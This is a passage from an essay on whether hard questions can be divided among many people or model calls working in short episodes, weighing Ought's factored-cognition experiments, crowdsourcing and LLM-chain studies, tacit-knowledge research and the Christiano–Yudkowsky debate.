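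Language models had also become good enough to take over some of the participants' work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, describes the research assistant Elicit as the "natural continuation" of the human experiments. Elicit helps people find and summarise academic papers, and Ought wanted it to answer questions by breaking them down. For example, it could break the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind into smaller ones, such as whether the participants knew who received a placebo, and eventually whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. Automating this is useful, but a question about a trial's design is much easier to break down than one about a reviewer's tone. In September 2023, Ought announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate company and transferred most of its staff there (Ought, 2023).

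### Were the trees too small and the workers too inexperienced?

Supporters of factored cognition reply that nobody should have expected much from small groups with little practice, and that the plan was always to use larger trees, trained workers and software that reuses earlier answers. The record supports them. In mid-2018, before any of these results, Ought planned to put off extensive experiments until its software could reuse people's answers. In its report on Relay and the first Mosaic sessions, it called the experiments exploratory and expected them to remain so for months. Stuhlmüller later explained that they were meant to get feedback on the set-up, because a larger experiment with a poor design would have been busywork.

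Derek Elkins, a research engineer, built a prototype for Ought that records how people answer questions and repeats their steps when the same situation recurs. He tried it on the lambda calculus, a simple formal language that can express any computation. According to Ought, human answers for two short expressions were enough to automate the evaluation of every later one. A few minutes of human work can therefore save a great deal of later work when the rules are exact. Nobody has comparable rules for recognising irony, so it is much less clear what the program could reuse there.

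The defence is right that a group that spends 72 minutes on a problem can't show what 10,000 hours would achieve, and that people who have never worked this way can't show what they would do after years of practice. But no puzzle in Relay would have taken a single competent programmer more than about 90 minutes, and the reading tasks took one person a few minutes. Even if the participants had solved everything, they would have matched only an hour or two of solo thought on questions with known answers, not a year of thought on a question without one.

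Lack of practice is a good explanation for the failures in Relay, where most volunteers worked on only a few problems. It is a weaker explanation for those in the 2019 experiments, for which Ought paid contractors and looked for people who would stay for months and build up skill. By that autumn, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week, and Ought still had no strategy that it considered sufficient. However, a few months is arguably a short time to invent a new way of working.

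Larger trees could also lead judges to reject more true claims. In the film-review study, arguments at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average, and the best rule accepted 42 per cent of the true claims. If the steps were independent and equally likely to pass, each had about an 81 per cent chance. At that rate, a 20-step argument for a true claim would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. Ought hoped that longer arguments would have easier steps. But for even half of the true claims to be accepted, each step in a 20-step argument would need to pass about 97 per cent of the time, and Ought's judges often couldn't agree about arguments with five steps.

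## What do other trials of divided work show?

Ought ran its experiments with small groups for less than two years. Crowdsourcing researchers, who study how to divide work among many people over the internet, have worked on the problem for much longer. They divide work because plenty of strangers will do a two-minute job for a few cents, but hardly any will take on a two-month one. Cognitive scientists have studied how a tool or method changes as it passes along a chain of people, and programmers now assign tasks to language models that retain nothing from one task to the next. None of these researchers set out to compare short episodes with a year of reflection, but they tried many more kinds of task than Ought did, and it is easier to see why some succeeded and others failed.

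### Small jobs in smaller pieces

People sometimes do better work in pieces even when they could easily do the whole job at once. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues had 110 people each do one kind of task both whole and in pieces. Some added up the ten prices on a receipt, all at once or by adding one price at a time to a running total. Others put seven lines of text in order, directly or by comparing two lines at a time. The rest transcribed 30 seconds of an audiobook, whole or in five parts.

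People made fewer mistakes on all three tasks when the work was divided into pieces. For the receipts, the estimated chance of a wrong total in the paper's statistical model was about 10 per cent when people did the whole job at once and 5 per cent when they did it in pieces. Dividing the receipts task added about 42 seconds (closer to 19 by the model's estimate), but across the three tasks 77 per cent of participants preferred working in pieces. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps made people write down things they would otherwise have kept in their heads. Transcription took about as long either way, perhaps because people who got the whole clip kept pausing it and so divided it up themselves.

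This is good evidence that dividing a job at natural points doesn't make the result worse. But the same person did all the pieces, so nobody had to get up to speed from a stranger's notes. The team also chose tasks with a clear right answer and an obvious way to divide them, and pointed out that many complex tasks have no such structure.

### Articles that no worker saw whole

A more ambitious project at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether strangers could research and write a coherent article when each saw only a fragment of it. The system, which Nathan Hahn and his colleagues describe in *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), answered questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, how to fix a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light, and which day trips from Barcelona are best.

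Each worker looked up information on one small segment of the topic. A machine-learning program sorted their findings into categories, assigned new work accordingly, and built up the article's structure as it went. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), the university's own account, reports that the team tried this on 11 questions at about $100 an article. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results, except when those pages were travel sites.

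The Knowledge Accelerator is encouraging for decomposed deliberation because nobody had to plan the article in advance. Aniket Kittur, who led the work, told Spice that in real research "you don't just pick an arbitrary structure and fill-in the blanks". People gather information, decide what is missing, and arrange the results according to what they have learned. Together, the project's workers did some of this, even though none of them had an overview of the whole.

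However, the program did have the overview, and kept it throughout the project. This was possible because tips about drains fall into groups that are fairly easy to recognise, such as chemical cleaners and plungers. A similar program could sort what economists have written about discounting into passages on economic growth, uncertainty and impatience. It would be much harder for it to detect that a passage on uncertainty undermines a principle someone has just proposed based on the passages on growth.

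The comparison also leaves out the most relevant alternative, which is one person working on the question for as long as the crowd did. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, $100 pays for nearly 14 hours of one person's time. Someone who spent 14 hours reading about blocked drains might have written a better article than either the crowd's or Google's top results. The study shows that short contributions can add up to something better than what was already online, which is a lower standard than matching that person's work.

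### Workers who make the plan themselves

Turkomatic resembled Christiano's tree more closely than any other crowdsourcing system did (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012, *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with Turkomatic*). A worker who received a job could either do it or split it into smaller jobs for other workers, who had the same choice. Other workers then combined the results.

Workers left to themselves usually produced an unsuitable plan or an unsuccessful result, according to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a page of shared study notes on this research. The most common problem was that the splitting never stopped. Some workers weren't sure how small the pieces should be. Others wrote divisions that one person could follow but that didn't work when different people took the parts. Workers who had lost track of the wider job sometimes listed earlier tasks as new sub-tasks,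 so the process repeated itself. For example, someone who receives only "write the introduction" might reply with "choose a topic, plan the essay, write it", and the next person starts the essay again.

Christiano's tree has the same weakness if each Hugh passes his question on unchanged, but Christiano could assume that a sensible Hugh wouldn't do that. The Turkomatic workers, though, repeated earlier work because they couldn't see it, not because they were foolish. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann found that quality improved substantially when the person who had requested the work could watch the plan develop and step in. That person knew what the whole job was for, while the people lower down in Christiano's tree are supposed to work without knowing this.

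A fixed plan avoids endless splitting but can make work too rigid. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) followed 22 workers in six online teams as they built websites. Each team had a workflow, a plan that divided the project into small tasks in a set order. The workflows helped people coordinate, but in many cases they also stopped workers from changing course when the project needed it. A related page of study notes, 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, attributes this partly to workers being able to finish their steps alone. They think about their own step and lose sight of the product, and the plan prevents them from switching to a better option they have found. Teams organised around roles could talk to each other and adapt.

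Retelny and her colleagues concluded that workflows may be unable to handle complex work at all, because complex goals always need open-ended adaptation. Six case studies of web development can't establish anything that general, and the claim relies heavily on earlier research about organisations. A tree of people who each think briefly is more flexible than these workflows were, since each person writes new sub-questions in response to the answers that come back. But someone near the bottom who realises that the original question was badly framed can only tell the person directly above, who has ten minutes and may not know the original question either.

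### Inherited tools and inherited theories

In a transmission chain, one person works on a problem and passes the result to the next, who tries to improve it. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with such chains. Participants had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel turns more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it starts faster if its centre of mass is in the right place.

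Each chain had five people, and each person had five tries. The next person received the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels got faster down the chains, but none of the participants could properly explain the designs. In a test of understanding that asked which of two wheels would go faster, people at the end of a chain did no better than those at the beginning.

In a second set of chains, participants also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. This made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most people wrote a simple theory about only one of the two factors. Their successors then experimented mainly with that factor, skipping exploration they would otherwise have done, and learned about it at the expense of the other.

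This matters for decomposed deliberation because its participants pass on little except theories. The wheel-builders could manage with a poor inherited explanation because they also inherited a measured speed and could test a new arrangement within seconds. A person who receives the note "birth dates don't matter morally, so discounting is a mistake" has no comparable way to test it.

Good methods can also die out because they are hard to pass on. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) had 3,450 people put an unknown sequence of numbers in order and pass their solutions down through 12 generations. A few participants discovered sophisticated sorting methods, which tended to survive if people in the next generation could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, these methods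 often disappeared, and the population settled on worse ones that were easier to pass on.

A chain of thinkers therefore needs some way to pick out the best earlier work. The people in this experiment had one, because they could check whether a sorting method worked quickly. If thinkers can't tell which of two moral arguments is better, the one that is easier to summarise in 100 words has an advantage.

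### Language models as forgetful workers

A language model can use its earlier work only if the prompt includes it. Each call to the model is therefore much like an episode, and a researcher can run a million of them without recruiting anyone. Crowdsourcing research applies quite directly to these calls. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers and puts crowd workflows and chains of model calls in one framework of goals and techniques, such as giving the same job to several workers to get more varied answers.

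In an early test by EleutherAI, an open research group, writing out steps helped GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, to solve nested sums such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), but accuracy still fell sharply as the nesting deepened. With one layer of nesting, GPT-3 was right 15 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 66 per cent when it wrote out each step. With three layers, the figures were 1.6 and 17 per cent. If each layer had had the same 66 per cent chance of success, three layers would have given 29 per cent, so the steps were also getting harder. When the problems branched into several sub-problems at every level, accuracy with decomposition fell from 22 per cent to under 1 per cent at three levels. On word problems, where the solver first has to work out which calculations are needed, writing out steps hardly improved on guessing.

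Current models do such sums easily, but small errors still add up over a long enough task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

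In each call, the system gave the model the current position of the discs, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and asked for only one move. It repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and threw out answers that were badly formatted or suspiciously long. It completed all the moves without a mistake, using a small, cheap model.

The arithmetic explains why voting helps so much. Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the system waits until one answer is *k* votes ahead, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

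[1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s).

With *p* = 0.998 and no voting (*k* = 1), the system would make about 2,100 mistakes in a million steps. With *k* = 3, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of making none, but this takes at least three answers per step, or over three million in total. The film-review study in the last section raised the worry that longer arguments give judges more chances to go wrong. This result shows that a process need not fail just because it is long.

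Voting only works if the right answer is the most common one, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of methods that give models more computation per question. If 60 per cent of answers share a mistake and 40 per cent are right, collecting answers until one leads by three votes gives the right answer only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single answer. Ought's judges had this problem when a quotation misled nearly everyone who hadn't read the whole review.

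Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the rule for solving the puzzle, so it didn't have to work out how to divide a Tower of Hanoi into single moves. Yang and colleagues find that a ready-made division suits tasks with a known process, such as the standard stages of software development, but can't adapt to an unusual case. Letting the model divide the task is more flexible, but the model may leave out necessary sub-tasks or add irrelevant ones. These errors are a milder version of what happened to the workers on Turkomatic.

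### Why the same team helps on one task and hurts on another

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams of them in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running a search, and respond to the results. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping total computation roughly equal.

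On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and neither has to wait for the other. On a planning task based on Minecraft, where making one object uses up materials needed for the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The agents used much of their allotted computation to message each other, and each had only part of the plan.

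Teams whose members did not communicate also multiplied errors about 17 times relative to a single agent, compared with about four times for teams whose coordinator reviewed their work. When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of attempts, adding others helped little or did harm.

The equal budgets are a fair reason to question the exact percentages, since short episodes are meant to use far more labour than one thinker would. A planning team with a hundred times the budget might catch up. But the extra labour would help only if the agents could use it to tell each other enough about the whole plan, and an agent that knows the whole plan is no longer working on a small part.

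### More hours for the same worker

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people gain more from extra time than AI agents do. The study comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The best AI agents scored four times as high as people when both had two hours. People were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32.

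But no participant worked for 32 hours. The 32-hour score is the best result from four separate eight-hour attempts, chosen by an automatic scorer. So it is evidence about separate attempts when there is a good way to choose between them. The evidence about continuous work stops at eight hours, which is short enough to count as one episode.

AI agents have also improved much since 2024. METR tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released six months later. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers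 measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence of any lasting difference between people and machines. The newer figures don't show that short episodes are enough, though, because an agent working through a long task normally keeps its notes and earlier steps, as the woman with a year to spend does, and METR's tasks have a clear test of success.

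### Three features that predict success

Three features of the work account for most of these results. Work divides well if people know in advance how to split it, if someone can check each part, and if the right answer to one part doesn't depend on the answers to others.

| Trial | Split known in advance? | Can someone check each part? | Do the parts interact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts, sorting and transcription (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Fewer mistakes, usually more time |
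| Web research (*The Knowledge Accelerator*) | No, a program found it along the way | Partly | Somewhat | Better than most web pages |
| Jobs split by the workers (Turkomatic) | No | Partly | Often | Mostly failed without supervision |
| Building websites (Retelny and colleagues) | Yes, but the plan needed changing | Partly | Strongly | Workers couldn't adapt |
| Wheel chains (Derex and colleagues) | Yes, one person after another | Yes, by speed | Strongly | Faster wheels, no better understanding |
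| Tower of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by voting | Only through the position of the discs | No mistakes in over a million moves |
| Financial analysis (Kim and colleagues) | Largely | Partly, by a coordinator | Weakly | Up to about 81 per cent better |
| Minecraft planning (Kim and colleagues) | No | Partly | Strongly | 39 to 70 per cent worse |

The trials were sorted this way after the fact, and some of the entries are judgement calls. The features also tend to occur together, so eight rows can't show how much each feature matters, but a few of the trials help to separate their effects.

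Not knowing in advance how to divide the work seems to be the least serious problem. The Knowledge Accelerator started without an outline and did well, because the program had access to everything the workers had found and could arrange it. On Turkomatic, nobody had an overview of the work unless the requester stepped in.

Good checks can make up for poor understanding. Most participants misunderstood how the positions of the four weights on the wheel interact, but they still improved the wheel because they could try a change and see the resulting speed. Relay's players could check only the final answer, since Project Euler doesn't show which line of a program is wrong, and 41 of them failed because of a single faulty line.

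Interaction between parts of a task causes the most trouble when a short message can't convey it. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on all the moves before it, but the positions of the 20 discs sum up that history in one line. In the website projects, a worker's choice might depend on what the client had said, what a colleague had tried and given up on, and where the design seemed to be heading, and no form in the workflow had room for all of that.

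### Where moral questions fall

Moral questions involve plenty of work that divides well. To decide how much weight future people should get, for example, someone has to find out how long nuclear waste stays dangerous and what economists assume about growth. These parts are easy to list, other people can check them, and the answers hardly affect each other. Testing a fixed principle against many cases also divides well, although each verdict can only be checked against another person's judgement.

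The rest of the question does badly on all three features. The woman can't plan her revisions in advance, and no scorer can tell her whether a step was right. Many people can vote on a step, which removes careless mistakes, but if most of them make the same error on first hearing a case, the vote will entrench it. Slow reflection is supposed to be valuable partly because it corrects such errors.

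The parts also interact by design, because in reflective equilibrium any principle or judgement may have to give way to any other, so no group can finish its part and put it aside. Suppose three groups work separately. One concludes that future people count as much as present ones, another that there may be trillions of them, and a third that people should do whatever helps the greatest number. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but together they seem to require people alive today to give up almost everything for the sake of the distant future. Whoever combines the answers will notice this and can send one back, but it isn't clear which one. The group that gets its answer back then has to weigh it against two others that it hasn't studied.

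A defender can reply that every move in the Tower of Hanoi also depended on all the others, yet short steps worked because each worker needed only the current position. Perhaps a moral thinker's progress can be recorded almost as compactly, as a principle, the reasons for it and a list of the cases that still cause trouble. The woman's forty revisions could then be forty handovers, each with a few pages of notes. That would fail if her next revision depended on things she had learned from her reading but could not write down in those notes.

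## Can tacit knowledge and understanding that takes long immersion be split up?

After nine months of reading about discounting, the woman with a year to spend can often tell that an argument will fail before she can say what is wrong with it. She can't put this ability into a note, because she doesn't know which features of the argument she is reacting to. Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge to describe cases like hers. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". Most people can recognise a friend in a crowd, for example, but any description they give of the friend's face would fit millions of other people. Even when the British police of the time had witnesses assemble a face from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, the picture was only one clue among several.

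Knowing the rule behind a skill is also different from having the skill. A cyclist who tips by an angle α can recover by steering towards that side in a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is her speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and Polanyi (1966) points out in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that nobody learns to balance by memorising it.

Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on many small clues while they attend to the whole they form. A doctor reading a chest X-ray attends to the disease and relies on shadows that she may not be able to list. If she concentrates on a single shadow, she loses the pattern, much as a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play. This is a difficulty for decomposed deliberation, which would give each shadow to a different person. Polanyi also thought that taking a pattern apart deepens people's understanding if they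 put it back together afterwards. But in a tree, the person who puts it back together has seen only other people's descriptions of the pieces.

People can pick up tacit knowledge quickly. In an experiment that Polanyi cites, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but they couldn't say which ones they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and then confirmed it. If a participant had stopped at that point and written a note for a successor, she couldn't have included the most useful thing she had learned, which was which syllables came before a shock.

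### Why nobody built the laser from the journals

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in laboratories that were building lasers, where it is easy to tell whether someone has acquired it because the laser either works or doesn't. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of high-pressure gas laser, the TEA laser, and other laboratories tried to copy it. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that were building one and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

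Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. They succeeded after visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had one, or after someone moved from one laboratory to another. Yet anyone who had built the simpler version of the device before could build another in a few days.

The shape of the electrodes caused particular trouble. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations left out the fact that precision hardly mattered. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to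 each other.

Some of this was secrecy, because the universities were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that published articles never contain enough for anyone else to repeat the work. People in a tree have no reason to hold back information, so the laser case exaggerates how much they would lose. But secrecy can't explain everything. One builder had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked, so he couldn't have written down the explanation even if he had wanted to.

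*Collins*, a set of course notes on Harry Collins's work, quotes a finding from his 1985 book *Changing Order* that is worse for decomposed deliberation. No scientist succeeded in building a laser if his adviser was a "middle man" who hadn't built one himself. In a tree of short episodes, nearly everyone is a middle man. Someone three levels from the bottom receives answers from people who got theirs from others, and passes on a summary of work she has never done.

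A later case involved much less secrecy. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals had a quality factor, a measure of how slowly vibration dies away, of up to 400 million. Western laboratories couldn't get above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team in Glasgow did so. They spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still failed. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after working 90 hours in a week, they measured over 100 million.

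The Glasgow team had learned many small things by watching their visitor. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they had used, and he sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. The most important lesson was patience. When several runs gave the same figure, the team had tended to accept it, while he would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

### What could better notes have fixed?

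Collins divides tacit knowledge into five kinds, and some cause much more trouble for short episodes than others. Knowledge can stay tacit because people conceal a technique or because a journal has no room to describe it. A co-operative tree with plenty of storage can avoid both problems. Abilities that people can't explain at all, such as speaking their native language grammatically, are at the other extreme. These aren't a problem either, because everyone who joins the tree already has them.

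Of the three remaining kinds, one is knowledge that is easy to show but hard to describe, such as how much grease is enough. Another is unrecognised knowledge, where an expert does something important out of habit and neither she nor her visitor notices. In the last kind, which Collins calls mismatched salience, an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. Mismatched salience is a serious difficulty for decomposed deliberation, because people in a tree learn from each other only through written questions and answers. The Glasgow team could have sent Moscow a hundred questions without asking about the length of the thread, since they had no reason to think their own was too long.

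But some tacit knowledge can later be written down, because scientists come to recognise steps they hadn't recognised before as they understand an experiment better. Collins mentions an Australian group that briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently, so watching an expert isn't the only way to succeed. He suggests that scientists could help each other by publishing how difficult a result was, for instance that it took 17 months and about 165 attempts. That fits in one line of a note, and reading it would have given the Glasgow team some of the patience they took a year to learn.

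### Skill people bring and skill they acquire

Polanyi concludes that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. This doesn't rule out decomposed deliberation, just as it doesn't rule out learning from books. Written messages work because the reader supplies the tacit knowledge herself. The important question is whether a person brings the tacit skill to an episode or would have to acquire it during the task.

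Collins illustrates the difference with a pupil who can say that Mr Jones taught him to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week. To follow the lesson, the pupil already had to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, that it can stand for a different number in the next problem, and many similar things that no textbook lists. He had absorbed these over years. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins likewise compares science to learning a language or a culture.

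Decomposed deliberation keeps the knowledge and experience people already have. A radiologist takes years to learn to read X-rays, but she then needs only ten minutes to read one, so she can do it in a single episode with no memory of earlier work on the case. The 12,000 people who share the question about future generations likewise bring decades of experience with promises, children, money and regret.

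They lose what the woman learned between January and December. She now knows which economists use the same word in different senses, and which objections sound strong but no longer worry her, for good reasons. In principle, the organisers could recruit people who already have this knowledge, which works for radiology because thousands of radiologists exist. But nobody has it yet for a new question, and the only way to get such people is to let someone think about the question for a year.

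Some skills also take longer to learn than others. The people in the shock experiment learned in one session which syllables to fear, and new participants could have learned this just as fast. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the shapes in a lung X-ray. Splitting up a task does little harm if each newcomer can relearn the necessary skill within an episode, but a great deal if the skill takes longer than that to learn and nobody has it at the start.

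### Could a tree have found Ramanujan's results?

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results. Other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them, but he often couldn't explain where they came from and credited his family goddess. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses him as an objection to Christiano's tree.

One story about Ramanujan involves a puzzle. A street has houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500, and the house numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as those to its right. What are *n* and *x*? Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. It solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and then it came to him.

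People working in short episodes could certainly solve the puzzle as stated. A few lines of algebra reduce the condition to

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

With that equation, 451 people can take one value of *n* each and check whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. Only *n* = 288 works, which makes *x* = 204. Finding a rule that covers every street is much harder. One such rule comes from the continued fraction for the square root of 2, which produces the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. In every second fraction, starting with 3/2, the top number is 2*n* + 1 and the bottom number is 2*x*. Anyone can confirm that 577 = 2 × 288 + 1 and 408 = 2 × 204, and a tree could check a proof of the general rule line by line. But the 451 separate checks give no hint that the problem is connected to the square root of 2.

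The essay's objection is that step-by-step written reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, but that is no reason to think it could have generated them. If Christiano's tree is universal in his sense, it has to do at least as well as a theorem-proving program that reasons as Ramanujan did. To do that, the people in the tree would need to replace the program's intuitions with steps they can write down.

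One commenter on the essay thinks they could, by working out why the program's methods succeed and then using those methods themselves, but worries about how long this would take. Christiano assumes that a tree with a budget of *kN* can dominate any computation that it could simulate with a budget of *N*, where *k* is a modest constant. If simulating the program takes 1,000 hours and *k* is 10, the tree would need 10,000 hours. But untangling an obscure program might require a new theory of how it handles uncertainty about mathematics, and the time needed to find that theory may not grow in proportion to the program's running time. If it grows with the square of the running time, the tree would need a million hours. The commenter thinks that even faster growth is possible.

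The same commenter suggests a less ambitious rule, under which the tree rejects any computation it can't understand within its budget. This might be sensible for someone who wants to avoid being fooled, but it would mean rejecting Ramanujan's results unless someone could prove them in another way without much work.

The objection counts strongly against the claim that a tree of ordinary people can match every possible mind. It is less relevant to how long episodes should be. Ramanujan saw the form of the answer as soon as he heard the puzzle, which fits easily into ten minutes, and a tree of copies of him would have his intuition at every level. Even a year of thinking about the street might not have helped ordinary people. Only the years Ramanujan spent with numbers before he heard the puzzle don't fit into short episodes.

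### Can people who only know algebra invent something that needs calculus?

Yudkowsky's 2018 challenge to Christiano is more directly about time. He imagines clever agents that each run for only one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra at most by the end of the day. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training a neural network that takes account of how the slope of its error changes without writing out the Hessian, an enormous table of second derivatives.

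For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table has a trillion entries. The method avoids it by computing only the product of the table *H* and a chosen direction *v*:

Hv ≈ [∇f(w + εv) − ∇f(w)] / ε,

where *f* is the error, ∇*f* is its slope, *w* is the network's current settings and ε is a small number. The formula fits on one line, and somebody who knows algebra could carry out the subtraction and the division. He would have no idea why anyone would want the result, though, and he would be very unlikely to think of it himself.

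Yudkowsky picked this example because it has no simple everyday comparison. An agent who doesn't know calculus can get some idea of a second derivative from the feeling of acceleration in a car. Yudkowsky doubts that any comparison could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for such an agent to use it in a design, and if one did exist, finding it would probably take someone who understood calculus. But each agent spends its one day getting to algebra, so the thousandth ends the day with the same understanding as the first, unless earlier agents have left something that lets it learn faster.

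He rules out the easy answer that the agents could follow the rules of a program that is itself intelligent, like the clerks who simulate a brain, and that the program might invent the method. The agents' understanding would then contribute nothing. Yudkowsky called such an arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and his replies make perfect sense to Chinese readers. Yudkowsky accepts that the whole room may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But the man can't use the room to order the meal he wants, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food. Similarly, decent people who operate a system that understands more than they do can't make sure that it uses its understanding decently.

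Ordinary societies also hold knowledge that no single member has. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, reports Collins's view that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, whose members' brains are connected like the neurons in one brain. Christiano's side could reasonably reply that a society isn't mindless just because each member understands only a little. But people absorb their society's knowledge by living in it for years. One-day agents would arrive with the culture they already had and could add only what they wrote down.

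Christiano answers the two halves of the challenge separately. On whether the system would share its members' aims, he says he never relied on the idea that good parts make a good whole. He expects harm to come from particular kinds of optimisation, in which a process searches hard for results that nobody wanted. He plans to start with weak agents that don't do this kind of optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing it, and repeat. This is a serious answer to the safety concern, but it doesn't explain how anyone in the system would learn a subject like calculus.

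Christiano offered to settle this point by experiment, though not by testing Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought his approach could do things that seemed to him even harder, and asked for a clearer account of what Yudkowsky expected to fail. Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would ease this difficulty somewhat, although he thought things could still go wrong with it. He objected partly to the one-day limit, which Christiano had accepted for the sake of training data. He was more pessimistic still about a civilisation with less able members, and wasn't sure that people of below-average intelligence who lived for a single day would ever invent the wheel.

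Ought's experiments didn't settle this disagreement, because their puzzles and reading tests used skills that participants already had. A proper test would need a subject that takes longer to learn than an episode lasts. For example, the organisers could recruit people who have never studied calculus, give each a day, and see whether the hundredth person can solve problems that the first couldn't understand.

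### The cost of catching up

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the time that newcomers need. Suppose that a task requires *W* minutes of useful work, each episode lasts *T* minutes, and everyone has to spend the first *r* minutes reading before they can contribute. The number of episodes needed is

W / (T − r).

If each episode lasts ten minutes and reading takes four, each person does six minutes of useful work. An hour of useful work then takes ten episodes, or 100 minutes. One person working without interruption reads only once and finishes in 64 minutes. The short episodes take about half as much time again, which a defender of them can easily accept. But the total time rises very steeply as the reading time approaches the length of the episode.

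| Reading per episode (minutes) | Useful work per episode (minutes) | Episodes needed | Total minutes | One person alone (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 64 |
| 8 | 2 | 30 | 300 | 68 |
| 9 | 1 | 60 | 600 | 69 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 120 | 1,200 | 69.5 |
| 10 | 0 | No number is enough | – | 70 |

In the last row, every person finishes reading just as the time runs out, so adding a million people would only add a million readings. Reading for ten minutes instead of four makes the lone worker only six minutes slower.

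When ten minutes of reading fills a ten-minute episode, there are three ways to make time for the work. Longer episodes help a lot, because an hour-long episode with ten minutes of reading leaves 50 minutes for work, and two people can finish the job. Somebody could also split the task better. If the reading covers two independent parts of the task, each person can read for five minutes and work for the other five. Or somebody could write a shorter brief that contains everything necessary.

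The calculation is too favorable to short episodes because it keeps the reading time fixed. Each person's work gives the next person more to read, as the ten-page document in Relay showed. If reading takes four minutes at first and every episode adds half a minute, the first person does six minutes of useful work, the second five and a half, and the thirteenth none. The group then stops at 39 useful minutes and never completes the hour of work. If careful editing of the notes cuts the growth to a quarter of a minute per episode, the group completes the hour in 14 episodes.

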